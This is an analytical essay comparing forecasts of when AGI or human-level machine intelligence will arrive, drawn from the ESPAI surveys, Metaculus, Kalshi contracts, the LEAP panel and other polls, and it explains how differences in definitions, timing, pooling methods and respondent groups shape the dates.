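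This rule of thumb does not work for every interval. Between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 to 38 years, while the wait for FAOL grew from 120 to 142 years.

### From 45 years to 18

Portfolio summarizes the series as a time horizon that shortened over eight years from 45 years to 18. Both figures are correct, but the difference between them combines two effects.

The number of years remaining is the forecast date minus the survey date. It fell by 27 years, from 2061 − 2016 = 45 in the first wave to 2042 − 2024 = 18 in the fourth. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are the change in the forecast date from 2061 to 2042. If the forecast had stayed at 2061, the 2024 wave would have found 37 years remaining, and a headline writer could still have reported that the time remaining had fallen by eight years.

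The changes did not come at a steady pace:

| Between waves | Time passing | HLMI date | FAOL date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 6 years | 1 year earlier | 28 years later |
| 2022 to 2023 | 1 year | 13 years earlier | 48 years earlier |
| 2023 to 2024 | 1 year | 5 years earlier | 18 years earlier |
| 2016 to 2024 | 8 years | 19 years earlier | 38 years earlier |

Over the first six years, the forecast time remaining until HLMI fell almost entirely because those years had passed. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier overall, and 18 of them came in about the next two and a half. A straight line from 45 years remaining to 18 would wrongly suggest a gradual change.

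Nineteen years may understate the effect of the news about AI, because without news, a forecast's median moves later. Suppose a researcher in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance by the end of 2024 and a 50% chance by 2061. When 2024 ends without HLMI, she has to remove the first 10% and scale the remaining 90% up to 100%. Her new median is the year at which her old curve stood at 10% + 45% = 55%. If her curve rises by about one percentage point a year, as the average answers did in 2023, that year is about 2066. To arrive at 2042 instead, she must have learned something that moved her date about 24 years earlier.

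The series gives no stable rate for projecting when the forecast date will match the current date. The last two intervals were each about fourteen months long, but the date moved 13 years in one and 5 in the other. Researchers who could foresee giving a date five years earlier in the next survey would also have good reason to give that date now.

### Old answers in new stories

The researchers who gave the 2042 date answered the survey in December 2024, but the results were published in September 2026, according to Portfolio. That delay of about 21 months is longer than the interval between the 2022 and 2023 waves, over which the date moved 13 years. It is not known what date the same researchers would have given at publication.

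The "18 years" figure goes out of date in a different way. A reader who sees it in autumn 2026 and counts from then instead of from the survey date gets 2044. Calendar years avoid that mistake, but the opinion behind them is just as old.

Publication delays can also make old results look new. Grace and colleagues released a preprint of the 2023 results in January 2024, three months after the survey, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* didn't publish the paper until October 2025. A journalist who goes by the journal's date will take two-year-old forecasts for recent ones.

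*¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a story on the Spanish-language news site ViveUSA, was online in November 2026, after the 2042 date had come out, but it still presents 2047 as a year that is already causing debate. It credits the journal and reports the 13-year shift from 2022 as a sign that AI could develop faster than people had thought. It dates the survey to October 2023 and includes the 2116 date for occupations, but it doesn't mention that AI Impacts had since run another wave and got dates of 2042 and 2098. The headline says researchers predict the year in which AI "takes control", but the article explains that the date doesn't mean that.

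Repeating an old result is harmless if the survey's date is given with it. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) also cites 2047 and attributes it to "a 2023 survey". The 2024 results were still unpublished, so 2047 was the newest estimate available. The review doesn't mention how much the date had already moved.

### Surveys that do not belong in the series

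AI Impacts can compare its own waves because it keeps the questions almost identical, apart from additions and minor edits to the task descriptions. Results from other surveys are not comparable with these waves, even when those surveys use the same words.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median date for "high-level machine intelligence" between 2040 and 2050. If that result were placed before the ESPAI dates, the series would move from the 2040s to 2061, stay there until the 2022 survey, and then return to 2047 and 2042. It would look as though experts had lost confidence in AI for several years and then regained it.

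The two surveys use the same term but define it differently. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. ESPAI's HLMI is a harder target, so one would expect a later date for it even if opinion had not changed. Müller and Bostrom also recruited differently, from groups that included conference participants and the most-cited authors in the field.

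The two surveys' dates differ by 11 to 21 years, and wording can easily produce a gap that large. In ESPAI's four waves, asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved the date by 75, 104, 69 and 56 years.

Surveys of similar respondents can also be hard to compare. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2019, the two conferences ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022, but they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. In its summary of the 2022 wave, reproduced on the link-sharing site Upcarta, AI Impacts warns that much of the Zhang survey's data is therefore "not directly comparable".

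A recent poll could cause the same confusion at the other end of the series. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. AGI already existed according to 22.3% of them, while 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer falls in the third group, which points to a date between 2029 and 2031. Beside ESPAI's 2042 date, this looks like another fall of more than a decade.

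Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The definition covers no physical work and sets no condition on cost. Respondents also chose a period from a list instead of giving probabilities, so the result is a median of best guesses and cannot be compared with a pooled probability curve. A researcher could tick "already exists" in the Cybernews poll and still give a date decades away in ESPAI, where machines would also have to do physical work, such as wiring a house, more cheaply than people.

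## The early-2030s date from the platform Metaculus

Metaculus collects forecasts of the same event for years, whereas each researcher in a survey wave answers once. Anyone can open an account, and users can revise a forecast whenever they like. The site's help text encourages them to do so "when new information becomes available". Users earn points for accurate forecasts and build up a personal track record.

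Metaculus publishes the weighted median described earlier as its "community prediction", usually alongside the lower and upper quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles).

Metaculus has two main questions about when AGI will arrive, and the early-2030s date comes from the harder one. Both questions can stay open until about 2200. For each, Metaculus publishes resolution criteria, the conditions under which the question counts as answered.

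### "Weakly general" AI

The easier question dates from January 2020. It first appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and it required a single system that could do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The test must be of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
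- Score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which the reader works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. The system must work from images of the pages and have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

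The system has to be integrated, so a bundle of specialised programs does not count. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game.

The question resolves after either a public demonstration that a system meets the criteria or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that it does. If people disagree about whether a system meets them, the question's author, listed on the site only as Anthony, and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

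The Turing test may be the hardest of the four criteria. A forum post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argues that it is, because no other criterion pits the system against people trying to make it fail. It is also the vaguest, because someone will have to judge what kind of test would have won the Loebner silver medal. Metaculus had a separate question on the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which it closed in March 2025 with the result "ambiguous".

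By March 2023, Metaculus (2023) had replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" with "weakly general AI" in the title of its easier question. Older articles that cite a Metaculus date for "the first AGI" may therefore refer to that question.

### The "first general AI system"

The question behind the early-2030s date opened in August 2020. It also requires a single system, but the criteria need only be within reach of "at least some humans":

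- Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
- Control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
- Average at least 90% on a multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects.
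- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, a collection of coding exercises, counting only one answer per problem.

The Turing test and robot requirements each need only one successful demonstration. The question's author and two AI experts can also resolve the question by vote, without a demonstration or a developer's statement.

The criteria have changed since the question opened. An earlier Metaculus wording, copied on the betting site Manifold, required both a 90% average on the multiple-choice test and at least 75% on every subject. By March 2026, according to the text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the 90% average was required. The change probably made little difference to the forecast, because the robot and Turing test requirements look harder to meet, but medians from before and after it are forecasts for slightly different questions.

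### Easier than HLMI in most ways

Each Metaculus question has four tests and no condition on cost, whereas HLMI covers every task and requires machines to cost less than people. A system could qualify on Metaculus even if it needed $1,000 of computing to answer each exam question. None of the tests involves running a project for weeks or taking responsibility for a result, which most jobs require.

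Some of the criteria are nevertheless difficult in ways that HLMI is not. The model car is the clearest example, because software that could do all the world's office work would still not meet the general question's criteria if no robot could fit the small parts together.

The Turing test requires a machine to pass for a person. ESPAI's respondents had to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and imitating a human comes close to being such an aspect. A machine could fail the test by knowing too much or answering too quickly and still be able to do every job.

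The limit of ten SAT exams restricts a system's training data. A model trained on much of the internet may have seen more than ten and so fail on this rule alone, however good its mathematics. The requirement for a single system is another extra condition, because a collection of specialised machines could reach HLMI.

HLMI could in principle arrive before either Metaculus question resolves, though almost everyone would expect the reverse order. There is no way to convert a date for one event into a date for the other.

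A related Metaculus forecast shows how much the general question can differ from ordinary ideas of AI progress. Users estimate how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In October 2025, the median was 32.8 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI at the time, October 2027, gives July 2030 for superintelligence. But the median date for the first *general* system was June 2033, almost three years later. A year later, the same calculation gives January 2030 for superintelligence, still ten months before the median date for the general system.

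Medians cannot strictly be added like this, and only about 350 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the general one. Some of the inconsistency may just come from differences between the two groups. It could also mean that users expect the robot or Turing test requirement to delay the general question's resolution until long after AI has become extremely capable.

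The Metaculus forecasts also don't assume, as ESPAI does, that science continues without major disruption. Users vote on "key factors" for each question, and in March 2026 the list for the general question included a war over Taiwan, with 84 votes, and strong US government regulation, with 52. Metaculus users who think a war is likely should allow for it in their dates.

### How the two medians have moved

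In February 2021, the Metaculus community expected the easier system in 2036, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that the community's forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year.

The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved slightly earlier, from 2 May 2027 in July 2025 to 19 April 2027 at the end of August. The median for its question on general AI moved later, from April 2030 in February 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026. The table shows months for which both medians are known.

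| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| End of July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| End of October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak question's median moved 16 months later, while each of the last two ESPAI waves had produced an earlier date for HLMI than the wave before. The latest ESPAI answers are from December 2024, so these shifts cover different periods and do not show that forecasters were losing confidence in AI as researchers gained it. The median for an event thought to be near also moves later simply because time passes.

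At the end of August 2025, the Metaculus community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points puts about 34% of the probability before 20 June 2026. If no qualifying system appeared by then, the same rescaling as in the example of the 2016 researcher would move the median to the date where the old curve reached 67% (34% plus half of the remaining 66%). That date is around the middle of 2029, about two years later than the original median.

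The actual Metaculus median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. That was 14 months later than the community's previous date, but about a year earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it. Users had apparently become more optimistic about AI progress even though their published date moved later. The straight-line estimate is crude, and some users may have left old forecasts in place, but the direction is fairly clear. The passage of time barely moves the HLMI median, which is decades away, because the survey's curve puts only a few percent of its probability in any one year.

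The slippage reversed between July and October 2026, when the weak median moved nearly a year earlier and the general median about two years earlier. An article that correctly gave October 2032 as the Metaculus date in July was misleading by October.

In the late-October Metaculus forecast, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so the community put a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Forecasts that users had not updated could explain this, but a past date can also be reasonable. The question resolves to the day a qualifying system first became public, even if the judges recognise it only later, so a user who thinks an existing system already meets the criteria should enter a past date. Such forecasts are partly predictions of how the judges will rule, and a ruling can move the median without any new development in AI.

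### Four tests reported as human-like AI

News coverage often turns the weak question's date into a date for AGI. The Decoder's article, for example, presents both questions as forecasts of "a human-like artificial intelligence". It describes the weaker form as a system that can do everything an ordinary graduate finds easy, and gives the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge* as examples. The criteria require only four such tasks, and those are two of them.

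The original title made the mistake easy to make, but some writers avoided it. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten called the event the "first AGI", as the title then did, but told readers that passing the four tests was easier than reaching full human-level intelligence.

Mixing up the two questions can distort a trend as well as a date. At the end of October 2025, their median forecasts were more than five and a half years apart. A journalist who cited the weak question one week and the general one the next could have reported a long delay to AGI even if nobody had changed their forecast.

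### Forecasters are not a panel of experts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, as The Decoder notes, so it is also a mistake to read the early-2030s date as the opinion of AI experts. Some users may be AI researchers, but Metaculus does not select them for that. Its open entry does not justify Longterm Wiki's description of "the informed forecasting community". Experts have a formal role only at the end, when two of them may help decide whether a system qualifies.

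The original text of the weak question cites two surveys of AI experts, notes their "stunning diversity of opinion", and explains that Metaculus users are being asked in the hope of narrowing the range. The Metaculus range is narrower. In late October 2026, the general question's quartiles were March 2028 and October 2036, eight and a half years apart, while the 20% and 80% points on ESPAI's HLMI curve are 79 years apart. But some of the narrowing occurs because Metaculus pools forecasts by median and ESPAI by mean.

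People who choose to answer an AGI question may also differ from those who skip it. Enthusiasts and worriers both have more reason to follow the subject closely, and both tend to expect AGI soon. ESPAI has the same problem to a lesser degree, but Grace and colleagues could compare respondents with non-respondents, whereas Metaculus has no list of people who decided not to forecast. Superforecasters, whom researchers choose for their forecasting records, gave much later dates on a similar four-part question in 2022, so the difference between groups can be large.

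The points system only partly makes up for this. Users who forecast elections and economic figures soon find out how well they did, but an AGI forecast gets its final score only when the question resolves, so someone who expects general AI in 2110 is unlikely to live to see their score.

### Would the winning system do people's jobs?

Critics of the criteria say a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most office workers. Exams and coding exercises are short and have known answers, while a job involves keeping track of a long project, noticing mistakes and dealing with other people. The general question is more demanding than the weak one because it involves a robot and adversarial judges, but neither tests long-running work.

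Traders on the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put the chance that the general question is too weak at 76%. The market's creator worries that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities could still qualify, and he will resolve the market by whether he feels comfortable calling the system that meets the question's criteria AGI. The 76% is very weak evidence because it comes from seven traders using play money, and the outcome depends on one person's opinion.

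Metaculus users do not seem to expect AGI to end human work quickly. In October 2026, their median forecast for the share of the US population employed five years after AGI was 39.7%. That would be a very large fall, but many people would still be working. This is weak evidence at most, because only 28 users had answered and jobs that machines could do may continue to exist for years.

However, the criteria are easier to debate than looser definitions because anyone can look up what would count. A reader who finds the model car test irrelevant can adjust the date, which she could not do with a forecast of "human-level AI" from someone who never defined it. Some users probably still forecast their own idea of AGI instead of the four tests, and the community median does not separate their forecasts from those of users who read the rules.

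The other main argument for the platform is its public record. Copies of the page from different months show when the date moved and by how much, without a 21-month wait for publication. They also make it easy to spot when a writer has picked the most convenient month. Metaculus updates continuously, but the membership of its crowd is always changing, whereas ESPAI samples a defined population but its readings are a year or more apart.

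### Bets on what a company will announce

News stories also quote AGI figures from betting markets, much as they quote Metaculus. On Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, a contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 44 cents roughly corresponds to a 44% chance. Each contract has a deadline, so its price reflects the chance of the event happening by that date, like an answer to ESPAI's fixed-years form.

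The largest difference is in the event being forecast. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet through which users can trade Kalshi's contracts, lists one as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI*, but the contract's rule is that OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI". In the regulator's record, the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), the contract has a more accurate name, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

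In April 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The last figure is below 50%, so the contract has no median date.

A broader contract, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI*, pays out if any company officially and explicitly states that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Terms such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count, and nobody has to test the system. A start-up would qualify if at least two of the listed news organisations had covered its finances or corporate profile. The contract would not pay out if a company built a machine able to do every human job but called it something other than AGI.

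| Deadline | OpenAI announces AGI (April 2026) | Any company announces AGI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | not listed |
| Before 2028 | 26% | not listed |
| Before 2029 | not listed | 64% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 71% |
| Before 2031 | not listed | 73% |

Prices for an announcement by any company were above 50% for the first deadline, so their median falls before 2029. In the same month, the Metaculus median for a general AI system was February 2033. Traders and forecasters could agree about the technology and still produce these two dates, because making an announcement is much easier than building the system.

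Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026) reported a Kalshi price of 42% as the probability that OpenAI "will achieve AGI" before 2030. But the contract is about an announcement, which a company may have commercial reasons to make early or delay. Metaculus also accepts a developer's statement, but only if it is a credible claim that the system meets the four criteria. When a Metaculus question is about an announcement, the title usually makes this clear, as in "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?", which resolved as "no".

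Drew suggests in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket may, "in theory", be clues to what people who follow AI closely expect. He also reports that companies are trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. The any-company contract bars people who hold such information from trading. If some trade anyway, the price may become a better guide to a company's plans for a press release, but an outsider would learn little from that about when machines will match people.

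The shape of the curve may be more informative than any one price. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of prediction markets and Metaculus questions from February 2025, endorses the curve implied by Manifold's markets, which rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. It argues that if AGI has not arrived by then, it has probably proved harder than expected, and governments have had more time to agree on regulation or a pause. Kalshi's prices for an announcement by any company follow a similar pattern, with seven percentage points added for 2029 and only two for 2030. A simpler explanation for announcements is that a company that wants to be the first to claim AGI also has little reason to wait.

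## How the date changes with who is asked

ESPAI and Metaculus put different questions to different people, so comparing their dates cannot show how much the choice of people matters. Measuring that requires putting the same question to several groups at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI dates from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

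### Another 2047

LEAP's experts are a broader group than ESPAI's. In 2025 they included 119 people who work on AI policy and 68 economists, as well as AI scientists and people from the industry. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, nearly three times as long as ESPAI's respondents.

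The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against 2025 performance. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming this happens, the year they expect it. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80%, but the year at 2047.

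That 2047 is a different forecast from ESPAI's:

| | ESPAI's 2047 | LEAP's 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues | Superforecasters |
| When | October 2023 | April to May 2026 |
| Event | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Most panelists agree that a system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work |
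| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | The event happens before 2100 |
| Pooling | Average of the curves | Median answer |

As defined, the panel's event looks easier to reach than HLMI, because the system can leave all physical work to people, fall short on a tenth of the tasks and cost several times a worker's wage. It must be on sale and outperform nine professionals in ten, but most people would probably still expect it before HLMI. Yet the panel's experts gave a slightly later date than ESPAI's researchers had given for HLMI more than two years earlier.

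One possible reason is that panelists had to forecast what other people will say. Someone who expects the technology in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2050. She also has to imagine that the panel will still exist then, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project. The institute revised that post and the accompanying report after readers objected that both presented forecasts of panelists' answers as plain probabilities.

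The 2026 post gives the AGI question in full, but its heading shortens the result to a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". A footnote defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote is probably a loose paraphrase, but it requires greater skill and omits the cost limit, so a journalist who copies it will describe a different event.

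### Taking out the condition

The experts' 2050 is the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance *if* it arrives before 2100. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by any year x is

F(x) = 0.8 × G(x)

where G(x) is the chance by year x given that it arrives before 2100. Applied to the published figures, this gives:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
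|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when 0.8 × G(x) = 0.5, which means G(x) = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them gives a date of about 2057. The true curve probably rises faster near 2050 than near 2065, which would make the date a year or so earlier.

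With the same correction, the superforecasters' forecast also reaches 40%, in 2047. The post doesn't give the quartiles of their forecast, but if their curve has a similar shape, it reaches 50% in the mid-2050s.

The size of the correction depends on the 80% chance the experts gave AGI before 2100. If they had given it 60%, G(x) would have to reach 83%, and the overall median would fall after 2065. If they had given it less than 50%, there would be no median date this century, although the conditional date could still be 2050.

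This calculation is approximate because it treats the panel as one person. The expert who gave the median probability need not be the one who gave the median year. Suppose that the panel has three members:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

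The medians of the first and second columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' own overall chances is 30%. Multiplying the medians is exact only when the panelists rank in the same order in both columns, so that whoever is surest of AGI also expects it soonest. Real panelists probably do rank in roughly the same order, and the institute could check by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

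### One question for several groups

LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave dates three years apart. Both groups answered the same question in the same weeks, so the difference is a fair measure of how much the date depends on who is asked. That gap is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% points. The post gives no AGI date for the public.

All three groups did answer the same question about a narrower milestone. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long the software tasks that a model can complete would take a human expert. LEAP's panelists forecast when a model will succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The nine-year gap is large for a milestone that may be only a few years away, and differences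 in definition cannot explain it.

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Hadshar (2023) reports the results on AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* One question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that meets criteria much like those of Metaculus' general question, except that it has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, and nine of those experts specialised in AI.

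The choice of who is asked appears to matter even more when the tournament is compared with Metaculus. Hadshar judges the tournament's criteria for "advanced AI" to be harder to meet than those of Metaculus' weak question and easier than those of its general question. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians for the two questions were 2028 and 2040, so its users would presumably have dated "advanced AI" somewhere in between. The superforecasters' date was at least 20 years later.

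Comparing the superforecasters' 2060 from 2022 with their 2047 from 2026 produces a false trend, because the two dates are for different events and only the later date assumes that the event happens before 2100. The comparison is also confusing because ESPAI's HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.

The public is not always the most cautious group. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) presented three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the results for investors. The AI specialists and the public gave somewhat more weight to rapid progress than the superforecasters did, but the groups' forecasts were fairly similar, and people within each group disagreed widely.

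The largest gap is between the public and the staff of an AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff the same month. Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, and 44% of them expected such a discovery to be possible by 2030.

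These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. The typical American does not expect such a discovery by 2030 (39% do), while the typical Anthropic employee does (91%). Neither figure gives a date, since the same 39% could result whether most of the public expected the discovery in 2032 or in 2070. A Nobel-level discovery is also a much narrower event than AGI under any of the definitions so far.

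The study's questions about people's own jobs are a poorer test of how forecasts differ between groups, because the answers also depend on the job. Staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expect 28%, but a software engineer and a plumber who agreed completely about AI would still give different answers.

### Groups that answered different questions

AI safety leaders have given one of the earliest survey dates. In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, and the median for a 25% chance was 2030.

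The organisers defined AGI as a system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They borrowed ESPAI's test for automating a single job and its instruction to consider feasibility. The result therefore looks comparable with ESPAI's date for the automation of every occupation, which was 2098 in the most recent wave.

However, the 65-year difference combines several effects. Automating 90% of roles is much easier than automating all of them, because the forecaster can leave out the hardest tenth. Summit respondents also named a year for a given probability, a question format that produced earlier dates in ESPAI. They answered 14 months after ESPAI's latest respondents, while AI was improving quickly.

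ESPAI's date for every task, 2042, is only nine years after the summit's. HLMI is still a harder target than 90% of roles, so the definitions alone might explain the whole gap. They might also explain little of it, with safety leaders expecting faster progress. Nobody asked the researchers ESPAI surveyed the summit's question, so there is no way to tell how much the definitions matter.

The latest date anyone at the summit gave for a 50% chance was 2045, whereas about 15% of researchers in the 2023 ESPAI put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2073 or later. A few summit respondents thought that including physical jobs had made their dates later, and one estimated that asking only about computer jobs would have moved the dates one to three years earlier.

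The 2022 tournament shows the opposite problem, in which one group gives several incompatible dates for AGI. Besides dating "advanced AI", superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between those points gives roughly 42% by 2070. But in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. That survey's definition required cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation.

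A journalist could report any of these results as the superforecasters' view of AGI in 2022. The follow-up survey had more superforecasters and did not include rewards for accuracy or team discussion, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. The replies were inconsistent even within that survey. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070.

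### Why groups disagree

Self-selection probably matters most at the summit. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to build a career around its dangers, so few of them become leaders in AI safety. The respondents were an unusual group. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25%. The 59 also included only attendees who agreed to make their answers public.

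Selection also affects Anthropic's staff, who chose to work for an AI company. Among the US public, people who use AI seem to expect more of it than those who don't. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news article about the study, reports the share of people who expect AI to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030. It was 28% among members of the US public who had never used AI tools, 56% among those who regularly use them at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff. Using AI may raise expectations, or people with high expectations may be quicker to use it.

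Anthropic's staff may have inside knowledge of what is coming. They often try models before release and have larger budgets for AI tools, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the study. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the study, argues that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so its experience may indicate what will happen elsewhere.

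TecnoAndroid reports that about a quarter of staff and about a quarter of the public believe AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. The two groups disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. If privileged access explained the gap, they should disagree about the present as well. Inside knowledge could still explain it, because someone who has watched several unreleased models in succession may know more about the speed of progress than about the abilities of today's products.

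Commercial interest is hard to separate from either explanation. Anthropic sells AI, and the value of companies like it depends on what people expect AI to do. This can affect even an honest employee's answer, since it is uncomfortable to believe that your employer is working towards something that will not happen. But the summit's respondents came from across the AI safety field, and many worry about the technology, so commercial interest is an unlikely reason for their early dates.

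Superforecasters are the only group here whom researchers select for accuracy. Most earned the title in earlier forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. Hadshar notes limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead. AI experts know more about the technology, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that most of them do not seem to have thought much about AGI. Few of ESPAI's respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, which supports that view.

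The 2022 tournament was meant to combine the two kinds of knowledge by having superforecasters and experts exchange arguments in teams. Over the tournament, the spread of dates for "advanced AI" shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI specialists. There were only nine specialists, so one or two people could have caused the increase. The superforecasters' convergence is not clear evidence of learning, because for distant events the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say.

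The two groups seem to disagree more about when an advance will come than about what would follow from it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study in which forecasters supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 18%. Sacher and colleagues found something similar about jobs. People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and this link is about equally strong among US workers and Anthropic's staff.

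### Track records

Forecasts of AI progress can already be scored, unlike forecasts of AGI. In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP's panelists also predicted the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest METR had measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

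On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than 80% of the increase experts expected for the rest of the year, and it had already passed the public's median forecast. Since the record cannot fall, the panel's forecasts will prove too low unless progress nearly stops for seven months. This one measurement on one benchmark is weak evidence that the panel's AGI dates are also too late. The panel's definition of AGI covers law, accounting and every other office job, and AI may improve unusually fast at software.

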